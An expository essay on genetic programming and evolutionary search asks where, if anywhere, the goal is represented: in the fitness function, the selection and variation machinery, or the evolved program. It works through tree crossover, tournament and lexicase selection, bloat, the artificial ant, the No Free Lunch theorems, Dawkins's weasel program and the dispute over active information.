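# Genetic programming and evolutionary search without a representation of the goal

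## What is evolutionary search, and where in it could a goal be?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding solutions to problems, modeled on Darwinian evolution. The computer holds a collection of candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps or copies some according to their scores, and alters the copies to make new candidates. It repeats this for many rounds. Engineers and computer scientists have used these methods to produce circuits, antennas, exam timetables, game strategies and working programs. In the classical form, the alterations are random, and the step that makes new candidates contains no description of what the candidates are for.

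A few terms cover most of it. The collection of candidates is the population. The fitness function is a procedure, written by the experimenter, that runs a candidate and returns its score. Selection is the rule that decides, usually from the scores, which candidates get copied or become parents. A variation operator is the step that makes new candidates from old ones, and the two classical operators are mutation, a random change to one parent, and crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, lay out the loop roughly as follows:

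1. Create a population of random candidates.
2. Run each candidate and compute its fitness.
3. Pick one or two candidates by lot, with odds that favour the better scores.
4. Copy, mutate or cross what the lot has picked, and put the results into the next population.
5. When the next population is full, go back to step 2. Stop when some candidate is good enough or the allotted rounds (generations) run out, and hand over the best candidate found so far.

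The lottery in step 3 is deliberate. The best candidate has no guarantee of becoming a parent, and the worst may slip through.

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, and the fitness function scores each one by running it and evaluating what it does. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, treat this as what distinguishes the method from the rest of evolutionary computation. Poli, Langdon and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic Programming*, describe the method as getting computers to solve problems "without having to tell them explicitly how to do it".

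Randomly changing a few characters of ordinary code will probably stop it from running. The standard remedy is to store each program as a tree. The expression max(x·x, x+3·y), for example, has max at the root, with one branch for x·x and another for x+3·y. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a randomly generated one. The result is still a well-formed program, so it runs and the fitness function can score it, even if it is useless.

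The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In the late 1950s Richard Friedberg, a medical student who had spent a summer at IBM, simulated a small machine called Herman and let it alter its own program at random. For each location in the program, his procedure favoured the instruction that had most often gone with a successful result. The method worked to some extent, but Friedberg was "not satisfied by the way it came about", as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*. A follow-up by Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), *A Learning Machine*, found that it could help to grade single instructions, and that it also helped to split a problem into parts and take them in order of difficulty. In the 1960s Lawrence Fogel evolved finite state machines (which step between a fixed number of states), and McDermott and O'Reilly think this was probably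 the first successful genetic programming. John Holland's 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, set out genetic algorithms, which evolve fixed-length strings of symbols. Cramer applied Holland's operators to programs in a paper for Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985). Cramer first wrote programs as flat lists of integers, saw that one mutation near the front could ruin everything after it, and switched to trees. John Koza, who filed the first application behind his patent *Non-Linear Genetic Algorithms for Solving Problems* in May 1988, is credited with founding the modern field with a 1992 book. McDermott and O'Reilly count the swapping of subtrees among his key innovations, though Cramer's paper already defines crossover that way. Koza certainly added a large stock of test problems that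 the method could solve.

### What would count as a representation of the goal

People who work with these methods often talk about goals. Whether the search itself contains a goal is a narrower question, and answering it requires a definition of "goal" that some things could fail to meet.

A goal representation is a state inside a system that stands for the outcome sought and that the system uses to produce or choose what it does. The state might be a stored sentence, a table of numbers or a setting in memory. A shopping list that nobody reads doesn't qualify, because it stands for an outcome but has no effect on what anyone does. A gear doesn't qualify either, because it affects what a machine does without standing for anything.

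This suggests testing whether a state represents a goal by changing the outcome it describes and leaving everything else alone. If the state does represent a goal, the system's activity shifts towards the new outcome, and the system uses different means where the old ones no longer work.

A planner easily passes this test. Suppose a household robot runs a planning program that stores the description "the cup is in the cupboard". The program looks for an action that would make the description true, and finds putting the cup in the cupboard. It lists what that action requires: the robot must be holding the cup, and the cupboard must be open. It then looks for actions that would meet each requirement, and works backwards in this way until it reaches something the robot can do now. Replacing "cupboard" with "sink" in the description changes the program's reasoning from the first step, before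 the robot has moved.

The same kind of reasoning can find a curve. Suppose someone wants a formula that gives 1 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, and assumes that it has the form ax² + bx + c. The value at 0 makes c equal to 1. The other two values then require a + b = 2 and a − b = 0, so a and b are both 1 and the formula is x² + x + 1. If they change the value at x = 0 to 2 and keep the other two, the same algebra gives x + 2, a straight line. In both cases, the algebra gets the formula from the description without trying any wrong formulas first.

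An evolutionary search can also find x² + x + 1, and Koza and Poli use this curve, between x = −1 and x = 1, as their teaching example. The search scores existing formulas and alters some of them, without solving for a, b or c at any step.

### Three places to look

In such a search, a goal could be in the fitness function, in the procedure that selects and varies programs, or in the final program.

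In the curve example, the fitness function compares each candidate's output with x² + x + 1 at dozens or hundreds of values of x and returns a measure of the total gap, where zero is a perfect fit. The function contains the target, either as a formula or as a table of values. If the target is edited and the search is run again, a successful run ends at a different curve and goes through different intermediate programs. By the test above, any system that includes this fitness function includes a goal representation, which is used to choose among candidates after they exist.

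Whether the search includes the goal depends on what one counts as part of the search. Koza and Poli list the fitness function among the things a human user must supply before a run, along with the ingredients of the programs, the settings and the stopping rule. In 1950, Alan Turing sketched the evolution of programs with the "judgment of the experimenter" in the role of natural selection, in a passage that McDermott and O'Reilly quote. In that scheme, the goal is in the experimenter's head. Writing the judgment as code puts it inside the computer, but it remains a separate part that the experimenter can replace without changing the rest.

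Fitness functions also differ in how much of the goal they contain. The curve example is unusual because its target is fully written out. If the candidates play a game, the score may be just the payoff, which doesn't describe the play that earns it. Koza and Poli say that the fitness measure "implicitly specifies the search's desired goal", and in most cases the goal is indeed only implicit.

A fitness function may also contain more than the goal. Cramer wanted programs that multiply two numbers, and wrote a function that gave a little credit to any program that changed its variables, more if an output depended on an input, more again if an input was a factor of an output, and the most for actual multiplication. His paper in Grefenstette's volume describes runs with a population of fifty that stopped at the thirtieth generation. They produced multipliers 72% more often than control runs in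 which only correct multiplication received more than a low nominal score. Both sets of runs had the same goal and differed only in partial credit. The 72% figure is weak evidence, since Cramer doesn't report the number of runs and remarks that in this language it is difficult *not* to produce multiplication.

Selection depends only on scores, so if two tasks happened to yield the same list of scores, the candidates would have the same chances of becoming parents. The rule that favors smaller errors is as close as the selection machinery comes to holding a goal, since favoring larger errors would send the search the wrong way. But this rule doesn't describe any curve, and it would work equally well for evolving an amplifier or a floor-mopping robot.

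Crossover and mutation do not even use the score. With the same two parents and the same random numbers deciding where to cut, they produce the same offspring even if the target is replaced with a different curve. This is blind variation, which means variation produced without information about which changes would serve the task. In Koza and Poli's account, it is part of the design, since a run follows the same sequence of steps from one problem to the next.

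Two qualifications apply here. First, the user chooses the ingredients that mutation draws on with the task in mind (for the curve, the four operations of arithmetic, the variable x and constants from about −5 to 5). The variation step therefore contains knowledge about the task, but this isn't a goal representation, because the same ingredients can build countless other curves and don't single out any one curve. Second, after the first generation the parents have been through selection, so the target has already influenced what crossover works on. The test removes that influence by holding the parents fixed. In a real run the parents change, and information about the target curve reaches the next batch of offspring through the choice of parents.

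The remaining place to look for a goal is the evolved program. A successful run produces a short expression equivalent to x·x + x + 1. It contains no table of target values and no measure of error, and it will compute the same numbers even if the experimenter deletes the fitness function. The constant 1 fixes the output at x = 0, but it is part of the answer, and nothing in the program uses it as a description of an answer still to be found. Changing it to 2 makes the program compute x² + x + 2, which also misses the old values at −1 and 1. In the algebra, the corresponding edit produced a new formula that met all three demands.

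That formula is too simple to generalise from. Evolution can also produce controllers that steer a robot or run an industrial plant, and a controller may well store a value and act to make the world match it. To find out whether a given controller does this, we have to examine its internal workings and apply the test. Its fitness score isn't enough to tell, because a program can score perfectly with or without such a state.

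In the classical search, the variation step is where a goal representation is most clearly missing. One question this raises is how the search succeeds. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports that Friedberg's random alterations went through several hundred thousand errors before the first successful trial on one of the simplest tasks he could think of. It estimates that a task made up of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing. Later searches with equally blind variation operators have designed circuits, so something other than foresight in the variation must account for the difference.

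The other question is whether such a search pursues a goal at all. A successful curve-fitting run ends at x² + x + 1, and it is natural to describe the run as trying to find that formula. The target is held in a separate part of the system that produces no formulas, and the part that does produce them would make the same ones from the same parents whatever the target was. Philosophers disagree about whether reliably reaching an outcome is enough for having it as a goal, or whether something in the system must also represent it.

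## How does genetic programming get from random programs to a working one?

A run begins with a set of functions and terminals that the experimenter has chosen. Functions go at the branching points of a program's tree, and terminals, which are mostly inputs and constants, go at the tips, or leaves. In the curve example, the arithmetic operations are functions, while x and the constants are terminals.

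Crossover can put any branch in any position, so every function has to accept whatever the other parts return and produce a value for every input. Koza and Poli replace ordinary division with a "protected" version that returns 1 when the divisor is 0, so that dividing by 0 doesn't crash a program during its test. The experimenter also needs parts that can express a solution, which is harder to guarantee. For example, programs built from arithmetic, x and a few constants can at best approximate the exponential function.

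The computer then builds each tree in the starting population from the top down, choosing parts at random. The "Full" method chooses only functions until the tree reaches a set depth, then only terminals, so every branch ends at the same level. The "Grow" method may choose a terminal before that depth, which ends the branch early. Many systems build half the population each way, with a range of depth limits, to get trees of varied sizes and shapes.

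Almost all of these random programs score badly, but some are less bad than others, and selection works on those differences.

In tournament selection, the computer draws a few programs at random, often seven, and the one with the best score becomes a parent. Crossover needs two parents, so it takes two tournaments. Selection is close to random when tournaments are very small, and almost all parents are among the best programs when tournaments are very large. With seven entrants, about 52% of winners come from the top tenth of the population. Only about 1 in 128 comes from the bottom half, because a program from that half can win only if all seven entrants come from it.

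Subtree crossover picks a random node in each parent and replaces the first parent's branch at that point with the second's (some versions also make a second child from the leftover pieces). In a tree made of two-argument functions, more than half the nodes are leaves, so a uniform choice would often swap one leaf for another and change very little. Many systems therefore pick a function node about 90% of the time. Subtree mutation grows its new branch the same way the starting trees were grown.

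A typical run has a population of about 1,000, tournaments of seven and some 50 generations, or about 50,000 programs in total. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of each generation, most of the rest are unchanged copies, and about 1% are mutants. Experimenters rarely go far beyond 50 generations, because a run that hasn't found a solution by then is unlikely to find one in a reasonable time. Koza and Poli mention populations of thousands or even millions, but smaller ones are still used. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) evolved 500 programs for 50 generations and relied more on mutation.

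It isn't obvious that genetic programming should work. In *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, Koza (1994) expects skepticism from anyone who has debugged software and knows its "brittle, highly non-linear, and perversely unforgiving nature". An example small enough to follow by hand makes the method easier to believe.

### A run with four programs

Koza and Poli work through an example in which a population of four programs is evolved to fit the curve x² + x + 1. A program's error is the area between its curve and the target from x = −1 to x = 1.

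| Starting program | Difference from the target | Error (area) |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | x² | 0.67 |
| x² + 1 | x | 1.00 |
| 2 | x² + x − 1 | 1.70 |
| x | x² + 1 | 2.67 |

Koza and Poli give 1.67 for the program 2, as does *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (2003), the version on Koza's website. The integral is 1.70, but the ranking is the same with either value.

The next generation also has four places. The program x + 1 has the best score and goes in unchanged. Mutation takes the program 2, whose tree is 2 + 0, and replaces the leaf 2 with a random branch, x/x. The new program always returns 1, which happens to cut the error from 1.70 to 1.00. The last two places go to the children of a cross between x + 1 and x² + 1. The program x, the worst of the four, isn't selected and dies out.

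Crossover is the important step. The tree for x² + 1 has a plus sign at the top, with x·x on one side and the leaf 1 on the other. If crossover replaces the leaf 1 with the whole tree x + 1, the result is x·x + (x + 1), which is the target, so the error is zero and the run stops. In Koza and Poli's run, x + 1 replaces one of the x's instead, which gives (x + 1)·x + 1, the same curve.

In its simplest form, crossover chooses one node from each parent. Since x + 1 has three nodes and x·x + 1 has five, there are 15 possible pairs. If the computer chooses uniformly, it has a 1 in 15 chance of grafting x + 1 onto the leaf 1 of x·x + 1. Replacing either x in x·x + 1 works too, so 3 of the 15 choices solve the task. In fifty crosses between these two parents, the probability of making the graft onto the leaf 1 at least once is about 97%.

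The usual preference for picking functions helps on most problems, but it makes this graft less likely because the branch to be replaced is a leaf. If the computer picks a function 90% of the time and any node the other 10%, the graft onto the leaf 1 comes up about once in 54 crosses.

Building the answer from scratch would take longer. Suppose the computer makes random trees with the same shape as x·x + (x + 1), picks each of the four functions equally often, and fills each leaf with x half of the time and with a whole number from −5 to 5 otherwise. About one tree in 1,600 would compute x² + x + 1. This comparison somewhat favors crossover, which started from two parents that already contained most of the answer, and the example was designed so that both were in the first generation. Koza and Poli call the example contrived and say that finishing after one generation is atypical. In an ordinary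 run, selection has to find and multiply useful parents over many generations. The example doesn't show whether crossover then succeeds by combining their good parts.

### How much information selection passes on

Koza points out that the state of the process at any stage is only the current population, and that only the observed fitness drives the process. The search stores no record of what it has tried or why a program failed. All its information about the task therefore comes from the fitness scores, and a tournament uses very little of the information in a score.

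A tournament picks one winner out of seven programs, which conveys at most log₂(7), or about 2.8, bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The result conveys less if some of the entrants are copies of each other. It doesn't show how much better the winner was, which test inputs the losers got wrong, or which branch of a losing program was at fault.

These small amounts add up. If crossover makes 900 of the 1,000 programs in a generation, with two tournaments for each, and the other 100 take one tournament each, there are 1,900 tournaments per generation. Over 50 generations, they could convey up to about 270,000 bits, or 33 kilobytes. That is more than enough to specify a short formula, although the real amount is smaller, especially late in a run when many programs are near-copies.

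Tournaments also depend only on the order of the scores. If an experimenter squares every error and the threshold for stopping, then repeats the run with the same random numbers, the same programs enter and win each tournament. Crossover cuts the trees in the same places, and every later generation is identical. The same is true of any other change that preserves the order and the ties. In the older method in Koza's article, each program's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, so the size of the gap between two programs' scores affects their odds.

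With tournaments, the search therefore treats two tasks alike as long as the programs rank in the same order, even if their scores differ. Take a second task whose target is the straight line x + 1.2. The four starting programs from the example, in the same order as before, now have errors of 0.40, 1.04, 1.64 and 2.40. The ranking hasn't changed, so with the same random numbers, tournaments would pick the same parents and produce the same children.

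The two runs separate only when a program appears that ranks differently on the two tasks, which happens as soon as crossover produces x² + x + 1. This program is perfect for the original task, but its error on the straight line is 0.51, worse than the 0.40 of x + 1. Until it appears, the existing programs rank in the same order for both targets, even though the targets are quite different, and that ranking is the only way the target influences the search.

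### Selecting on one test at a time

A total score throws away information that the computer has already paid for. The program has run on every test input, and the separate errors are available, but a tournament compares only their sum. Lexicase selection uses the separate errors. As Hernandez and colleagues describe it, each choice of a parent goes as follows:

1. Put the test cases in a random order and start with the whole population.
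2. Keep only the programs with the best result on the first test case.
3. Of those, keep only the programs with the best result on the next case, and carry on down the list.
4. Stop when one program is left. If several survive all the cases, pick one of them at random.

The order of the cases changes every time, so different programs get selected. Suppose the curve-fitting task has just three test cases, x = −1, 0 and 1, with right answers 1, 1 and 3, and the population consists of x + 1, the constant 1 and 3x.

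| Program | Error at −1 | Error at 0 | Error at 1 | Total error | Chance of selection by lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3x | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1/3 |

3x has by far the worst total of the three, so it loses any tournament that includes one of the others. But it is the only program that gets x = 1 right, so it becomes the parent whenever that case comes first in the order, which happens a third of the time. Lexicase selection therefore preserves specialists like 3x, and their branches remain available for crossover.

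A lexicase choice can also convey more information than a tournament. Any program in the population could be selected, so a choice from 1,000 programs can convey up to about 10 bits. Under lexicase selection, the search treats two tasks alike only if they rank the programs in the same order on every test case, not just by total score. But the search still receives only rankings, which contain no instructions for improving a program.

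Plain lexicase is often too strict for tasks with continuous errors. Two programs rarely have exactly the same error, so the first test case tends to eliminate all but one. The variant ε-lexicase keeps every program whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best, and usually sets ε from the spread of errors in the population. The sizes of the errors therefore matter again, as well as their order.

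Hernandez and colleagues tested this variant indirectly. They had a language model read about selection methods and then write a selection procedure for a genetic programming system. In their best configuration, the model consistently wrote a version of ε-lexicase. On six sets of real data, including the strength of concrete and the resistance of yacht hulls, with 21 runs on each, the generated procedures performed about as well as a standard ε-lexicase and generally better than tournaments. The rest of the system, including ordinary crossover and mutation, stayed the same, so the improvement came from making more use of the errors when choosing parents. Six datasets are not many, but they also cite an earlier comparison on 26 problems in which a form of ε-lexicase did best. That form tested the programs on random subsets of the data, which may explain part of its advantage.

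### Bloat

Programs tend to get longer during a run, often without any gain in score, which researchers call bloat. Even the starting population in the small example contains some useless code. Koza and Poli draw the full tree for x + 1 as (x + 1) − 0, and a fitness function that compares outputs gives both versions the same score. In x + 1 + 0·(…), the brackets can hold a useless branch of any size, and crossover can keep rewriting that branch without changing the output.

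One proposed explanation is that such padding protects a program's children. Most random changes to working code make it worse. If a large part of a program has no effect, crossover will often cut there, and the child will keep its parent's score. Selection then favors programs with a lot of padding.

Another explanation for bloat is that long programs are more numerous. A given behavior can usually be written in many more ways with 50 nodes than with 10, so a search that wanders among equally good programs will tend to end up among the longer ones. Langdon and Poli, in *Why Ants are Hard*, sampled programs for a standard test problem and found that the links between programs with equal scores became denser roughly in proportion to program length, which they regard as part of the cause of bloat.

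Langdon (1997) tried to separate the possible causes of bloat with an experiment on the same problem. He compared a population with simulated annealing and hill climbing, which change a single program step by step. When the mutation operator favored neither longer nor shorter programs, programs bloated in the population but not under the other two methods. Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes. The bias of a particular mutation operator can't be the only one, because programs in the population still grew without it.

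Bloat slows a run, because running time grows roughly in proportion to the average size of the programs. Most experimenters therefore limit program size. Hernandez and colleagues, for instance, cap trees at a depth of 17 and treat programs with more than 100 nodes as invalid. The limit works, but experimenters have to add it as a separate rule, because a score that measures only performance does not favor short programs.

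### The artificial ant

The test problem in these experiments is a simulated ant that looks for food. It moves on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where 89 pellets form a winding path known as the Santa Fe trail. The trail has gaps, some of them at corners. A program can make the ant step forward, turn left or turn right. It can also check for food on the square directly in front of the ant and run one of two branches depending on the result. The other functions carry out two or three instructions in a row. The program repeats until the ant has used up its allowance of moves. Each walk receives a single score from 0 to 89, the number of pellets eaten.

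Koza's 1992 book prints an evolved program of 18 nodes that eats all the food. It works like this:

1. If there is food ahead, step onto it, and start again.
2. If not, turn left and check there. If there is food, step onto it.
3. If there was none on the left, turn to the right-hand side and check that.
4. If there is none there either, face the original direction, take one step forward and start again.

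The ant follows the trail while it can see it, looks to both sides when it loses the trail, and crosses a gap by going straight. Even this short program has some unnecessary steps, such as turning right, left, and right again where one right turn would do.

The program's 18 nodes don't record where the food is, how long the trail is or where it turns. They don't store the number 89 or count what the ant has eaten. On a different trail, the instructions stay the same, and the ant takes a different route only because its check for food gives different results. The map is in the simulator that the fitness function uses. The program is a routine that suits the trail, and it includes checking both sides before crossing a gap. It can do well because the trail has short gaps and nearby corners, and it might do badly on a trail with wider gaps.

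### Is it better than random search?

Koza took seriously the objection that genetic programming, with 50,000 attempts, might succeed just by chance. McDermott and O'Reilly recount that the early work kept mutation to a minimum to make clear that the method differed from random search. Without mutation, no new random code enters after the first generation, so any later improvement has to come from copying and recombining existing code.

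Koza and Poli also use the best score in the first generation, which is a blind random search, as a baseline for later generations. In the curve example, the best random program has an error of 0.67, and the best program in the next generation has an error of zero. Beating the baseline shows that the run is making progress, but it is an easy test because the first generation contains only 1,000 programs, while the whole run tries 50,000. A fairer comparison would be with the best of 50,000 random programs.

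In the fairer comparison on the ant problem, Langdon and Poli found that the published results of genetic programming, simulated annealing and hill climbing on the Santa Fe trail were not much better than those of random search. The ant was one of the problems Koza had used to demonstrate genetic programming. Evolution did find many working ants, but this was weaker evidence for the power of the method than it had seemed.

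Christensen and Oppacher did better still in *Solving the Artificial Ant on the Santa Fe Trail Problem* (2007) by systematically searching small trees and using them to make subroutines for genetic programming. They needed 20,696 fitness evaluations, less than half as many as a typical run of 1,000 programs over 50 generations. They reported that this beat any published result they knew of. Solutions to the ant problem can be short, which helps any method that starts with small programs.

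Changing the score also helped. Langdon and Poli (1998) altered the ant problem so that the ant had to follow the trail in approximately the right order and find food quickly. In the original version, an ant that picks up pellets by blundering across the trail in several places can get the same credit as one that has followed the trail from the start. With the new fitness function, which included more of what the experimenters knew about following a trail, a simple genetic programming system performed about three times better.

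## Where does the knowledge of the task come from?

The ant runs went better when Langdon and Poli put more of what they knew about following a trail into the score. A general theorem about search shows that some knowledge of this kind is necessary.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search methods that score one candidate at a time and choose the next based on all the candidates and scores so far. They proved that all such methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well on average over all possible score functions. On that average, hill climbing does no better than hill descending or random guessing. This holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores found.

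Evolutionary searches often produce the same program twice, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct candidates. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that a search can also store old scores and look them up. A search that reruns programs wastes time and can be worse than random guessing.

### Three candidates and eight tasks

Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, are arranged in a row and each scores either 0 (bad) or 1 (good), so there are eight possible score functions. Two search methods get two tries each, and both start with A. The local search then tries A's neighbor B if A is good, or the more distant C if A is bad. The contrary search does the opposite. The table shows how many good candidates each method finds.

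| Scores of A, B, C | Local search | Contrary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The local search wins when A and B have the same score and C differs. The contrary search wins when good and bad scores alternate along the row, so the wins cancel out.

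The mathematician Olle Häggström (2005) explains in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* why this has to happen. Picking one of the eight functions at random is the same as tossing a coin for each candidate separately, so A's score gives no information about B or C, and it makes no difference which of them the search tries next. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other. He considers the theorem correct but banal.

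### Why real tasks escape the average

If we remove the two alternating tasks from the table, the local search finds 7 good candidates in the remaining six tasks and the contrary search finds 5. Two random tries per task would find 6 on average. When the tasks have something in common, a method can do better or worse than guessing, depending on whether it suits them.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss the exact condition under which all methods tie. If every score function in a set is equally likely, this happens if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. The six remaining tasks fail this condition, because shuffling 0, 0, 1 can produce 0, 1, 0, which we removed. Igel and Toussaint say that the classes of problems people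 meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either.

In genetic programming, the set of curve-fitting tasks isn't closed under permutation. The padded program (x + 1) − 0 always gets the same score as x + 1. Shuffling the scores among all the programs would usually give these two different scores, which no fitness function that compares outputs could produce.

This doesn't show that genetic programming is a good method for those tasks. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure in a problem is no reason to prefer a method unless the method fits that structure, and Wolpert repeats the warning in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Wolpert and Macready also prove that every method ties again when the average runs over all the ways that tasks could be distributed. Genetic programming relies on children scoring somewhat like their parents. If a program's score were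 unrelated to the scores of programs built from its parts, selecting good parents would be pointless.

### What the experimenter supplies

Much of the fit between method and task comes from choices that the experimenter makes before the run.

One source of knowledge about the task is the instruction set. In the earlier calculation, with four arithmetic functions, about one random tree in 1,600 computed x² + x + 1. Suppose the experimenter adds four functions that never help. Each of the tree's three function nodes is then half as likely to be right, and only about one tree in 13,000 works. Leaving out the useless functions therefore makes the search eight times easier, even though the experimenter has specified nothing about the particular curve.

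The encoding, or how the computer stores a program, determines which programs are one mutation apart. Cramer's change of encoding from flat lists to trees mattered because it made children more likely to score somewhat like their parents.

The test cases determine what counts as a solution. Suppose the experimenter wants the curve x² + x + 1 but tests only at x = −1, 0 and 1. The formula x³ + x² + 1 also gives the right answers, 1, 1 and 3, because x³ equals x at all three points. Nothing in the run favors the intended formula over this one. A fourth test at x = 2 would distinguish them, since the intended formula gives 7 there and the other gives 13, but the experimenter has to think of adding it.

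Partial credit can make the biggest difference of all, and a well-known toy program shows how big.

### The weasel program

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that evolves the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from a random string. The phrase has 28 characters, each of which can be any of 26 letters or a space. The program makes copies of the current string with occasional random errors and keeps the copy that most resembles the target phrase.

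There are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings of 28 characters drawn from 27 symbols. Suppose the exact phrase scores 1 and every other string scores 0. All wrong strings then score the same, so selection cannot guide the search toward the phrase. Blind guessing at a billion strings per second would take about 4 × 10²³ years on average.

Now suppose the score is the number of correct characters. The simplest version of the search works like this:

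1. Pick one of the 28 positions at random.
2. Replace its character with one of the other 26, also at random.
3. Keep the new string unless its score is lower than the old one's.
4. Repeat until all 28 characters are correct.

When k characters are wrong, the chance of picking a wrong one is k/28 and the chance of replacing it with the right character is 1/26. An improvement therefore takes 728/k tries on average. A random string usually has about 27 wrong characters, so the first improvement takes about 27 tries. The last one takes 728, because 27 of the 28 characters are already correct and most mutations damage one of them. The whole search takes about 2,800 tries.

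A more orderly search would go through the positions in turn and test the other 26 characters at each until the score rises. This would need at most 28 × 26 = 728 tries after the first. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, the evolutionary biologist Joe Felsenstein (2009) gives about the same figure for one version of Dawkins's program.

The mutations in the four-step search are equally blind under both scores, and both scores contain the whole target phrase, since the computer needs it to recognise an exact match. The search becomes easy under the second score because partly correct strings also earn points and each character contributes independently. A correct W adds one point whatever the other 27 characters are.

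Dawkins wrote the program to show how much faster cumulative selection is than getting everything right in a single step. He also called it misleading as a model of nature, because it scores every string by its resemblance to a distant target. Natural selection has no such target; whether an animal survives and breeds depends on how its body works now, not on its resemblance to some future descendant.

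### The dispute over active information

William Dembski and Robert Marks drew a different conclusion from the weasel. Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design (ID), the view that an intelligent agent must have helped produce complex living things. In a 2009 article, the two defined active information, which measures how much better a search does than blind guessing. For the weasel, Felsenstein divides about 10⁴⁰ tries by 728 and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives about 124 bits. Dembski and Marks argue that these bits came from knowledge of the fitness function, which someone had put in beforehand, and not from the search itself.

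In *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper*, Dembski (2010) posted the abstract of a follow-up paper he wrote with Marks, Winston Ewert and George Montañez about the weasel program. The paper treats the score as output from an oracle that contains the answer. The search extracts information by querying the oracle repeatedly, and the programmer's job is to make the queries efficient.

A later paper by Dembski, Ewert and Marks generalises the claim. It represents a search by the probabilities of its possible final results, and any set of results can be the target. If a blind guess hits the target with probability p, the chance of success averaged over all possible searches is also p. So at most a fraction p/q of the searches can succeed with probability q or more, or the average would exceed p. If a blind guess has one chance in a million, at most one search in 500,000 succeeds at least half the time.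 Dembski and his coauthors conclude that finding a good search requires at least as much information as the search saves, in this case about 19 bits.

Häggström's reply came before this work and deals with Dembski's 2002 book, *No Free Lunch*, which applied Wolpert and Macready's theorem to biology. Dembski argues there that evolution does no better than blind search if nature's fitness function is like a random draw from all possible functions, and that otherwise a designer must have set the function up.

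Häggström rejects both branches. If the fitness function were drawn uniformly at random, the fitness of one DNA sequence would have nothing to do with the fitness of its neighbors. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with a random one, and given the human mutation rate, we would all be dead. Real fitness functions are clustered, which means that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. On the second branch, he sees nothing mysterious in clustering. Similar causes often have similar effects, so there is no reason to expect the laws of nature to produce a uniformly random fitness function.

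Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, answer the later, more general version. They point out that "all possible searches" includes searches that ignore fitness and searches that move towards lower fitness. Searches that move towards higher fitness are already rare in that collection. Their example is an organism with 1,000 DNA bases, which has 3,000 neighbors that differ from it by one base. In each generation it changes into the fittest neighbor if that is an improvement. After one step from a random start, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a blind guess to be at the fittest sequence of all, whatever the fitness function.

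The factor of 3,001 counters the claim that a better-than-average search needs a designer, but it doesn't explain how evolution finds good organisms. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², so 3,001 times the chance of a blind guess is still practically zero. English also simulated the climber on a surface where each sequence's fitness is random and unrelated to the others'. The climber typically got stuck at a sequence better than 99.98% of the rest, but still far from the best.

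Smoothness makes the larger difference. If each base contributed to fitness separately, as the characters do in the weasel program, the climber would fix one base per step and reach the best sequence within 1,000 steps from any start. Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics makes real fitness surfaces much smoother than random ones, because most things interact only weakly. Felsenstein's earlier post gives an example: moving a pebble in his back yard doesn't rearrange the trees and fences.

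The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what follows from it. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein responds to Ewert, who had pointed out that Felsenstein and English don't dispute any of the theorems.

Dembski and Marks are largely right about engineered searches. Dawkins typed in the weasel phrase, Cramer decided which partly working multiplication programs deserved credit, and many runs would fail without such choices. But "information put in beforehand" can mean either the answer itself or a condition that determines the answer. Someone who asks for a whole number whose square is 2,209 has fixed the answer, 47, without necessarily knowing it. Similarly, a fitness function that scores game-playing programs by their payoff determines which programs are good, but somebody or something still has to find one. Active information doesn't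 distinguish this case from the weasel, because it measures only how much a search improves on blind guessing.

The claim about natural evolution doesn't follow. The rarity of good searches in a vast collection would be evidence that someone chose one only if nature would otherwise have drawn from that collection at random, and no one has given a reason to think so. Felsenstein adds that even if a designer did make fitness surfaces smooth, natural selection would then produce the organisms. The argument would at most support a designer of physical laws. Felsenstein and English also object to treating evolution as a search for a target, since a species can flourish without reaching the fittest possible form.

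Häggström notes that clustering doesn't guarantee that evolution can reach the highest peaks. Whether evolution could have produced a particular organ depends on the actual fitness surface, which these theorems don't describe.

### Can a population store knowledge of its task?

So far, the knowledge has been in the fitness function and the experimenter's choices. Some of it also ends up in the population. By the end of a weasel run, mutation and selection have copied the whole phrase from the fitness function into the string, one character at a time.

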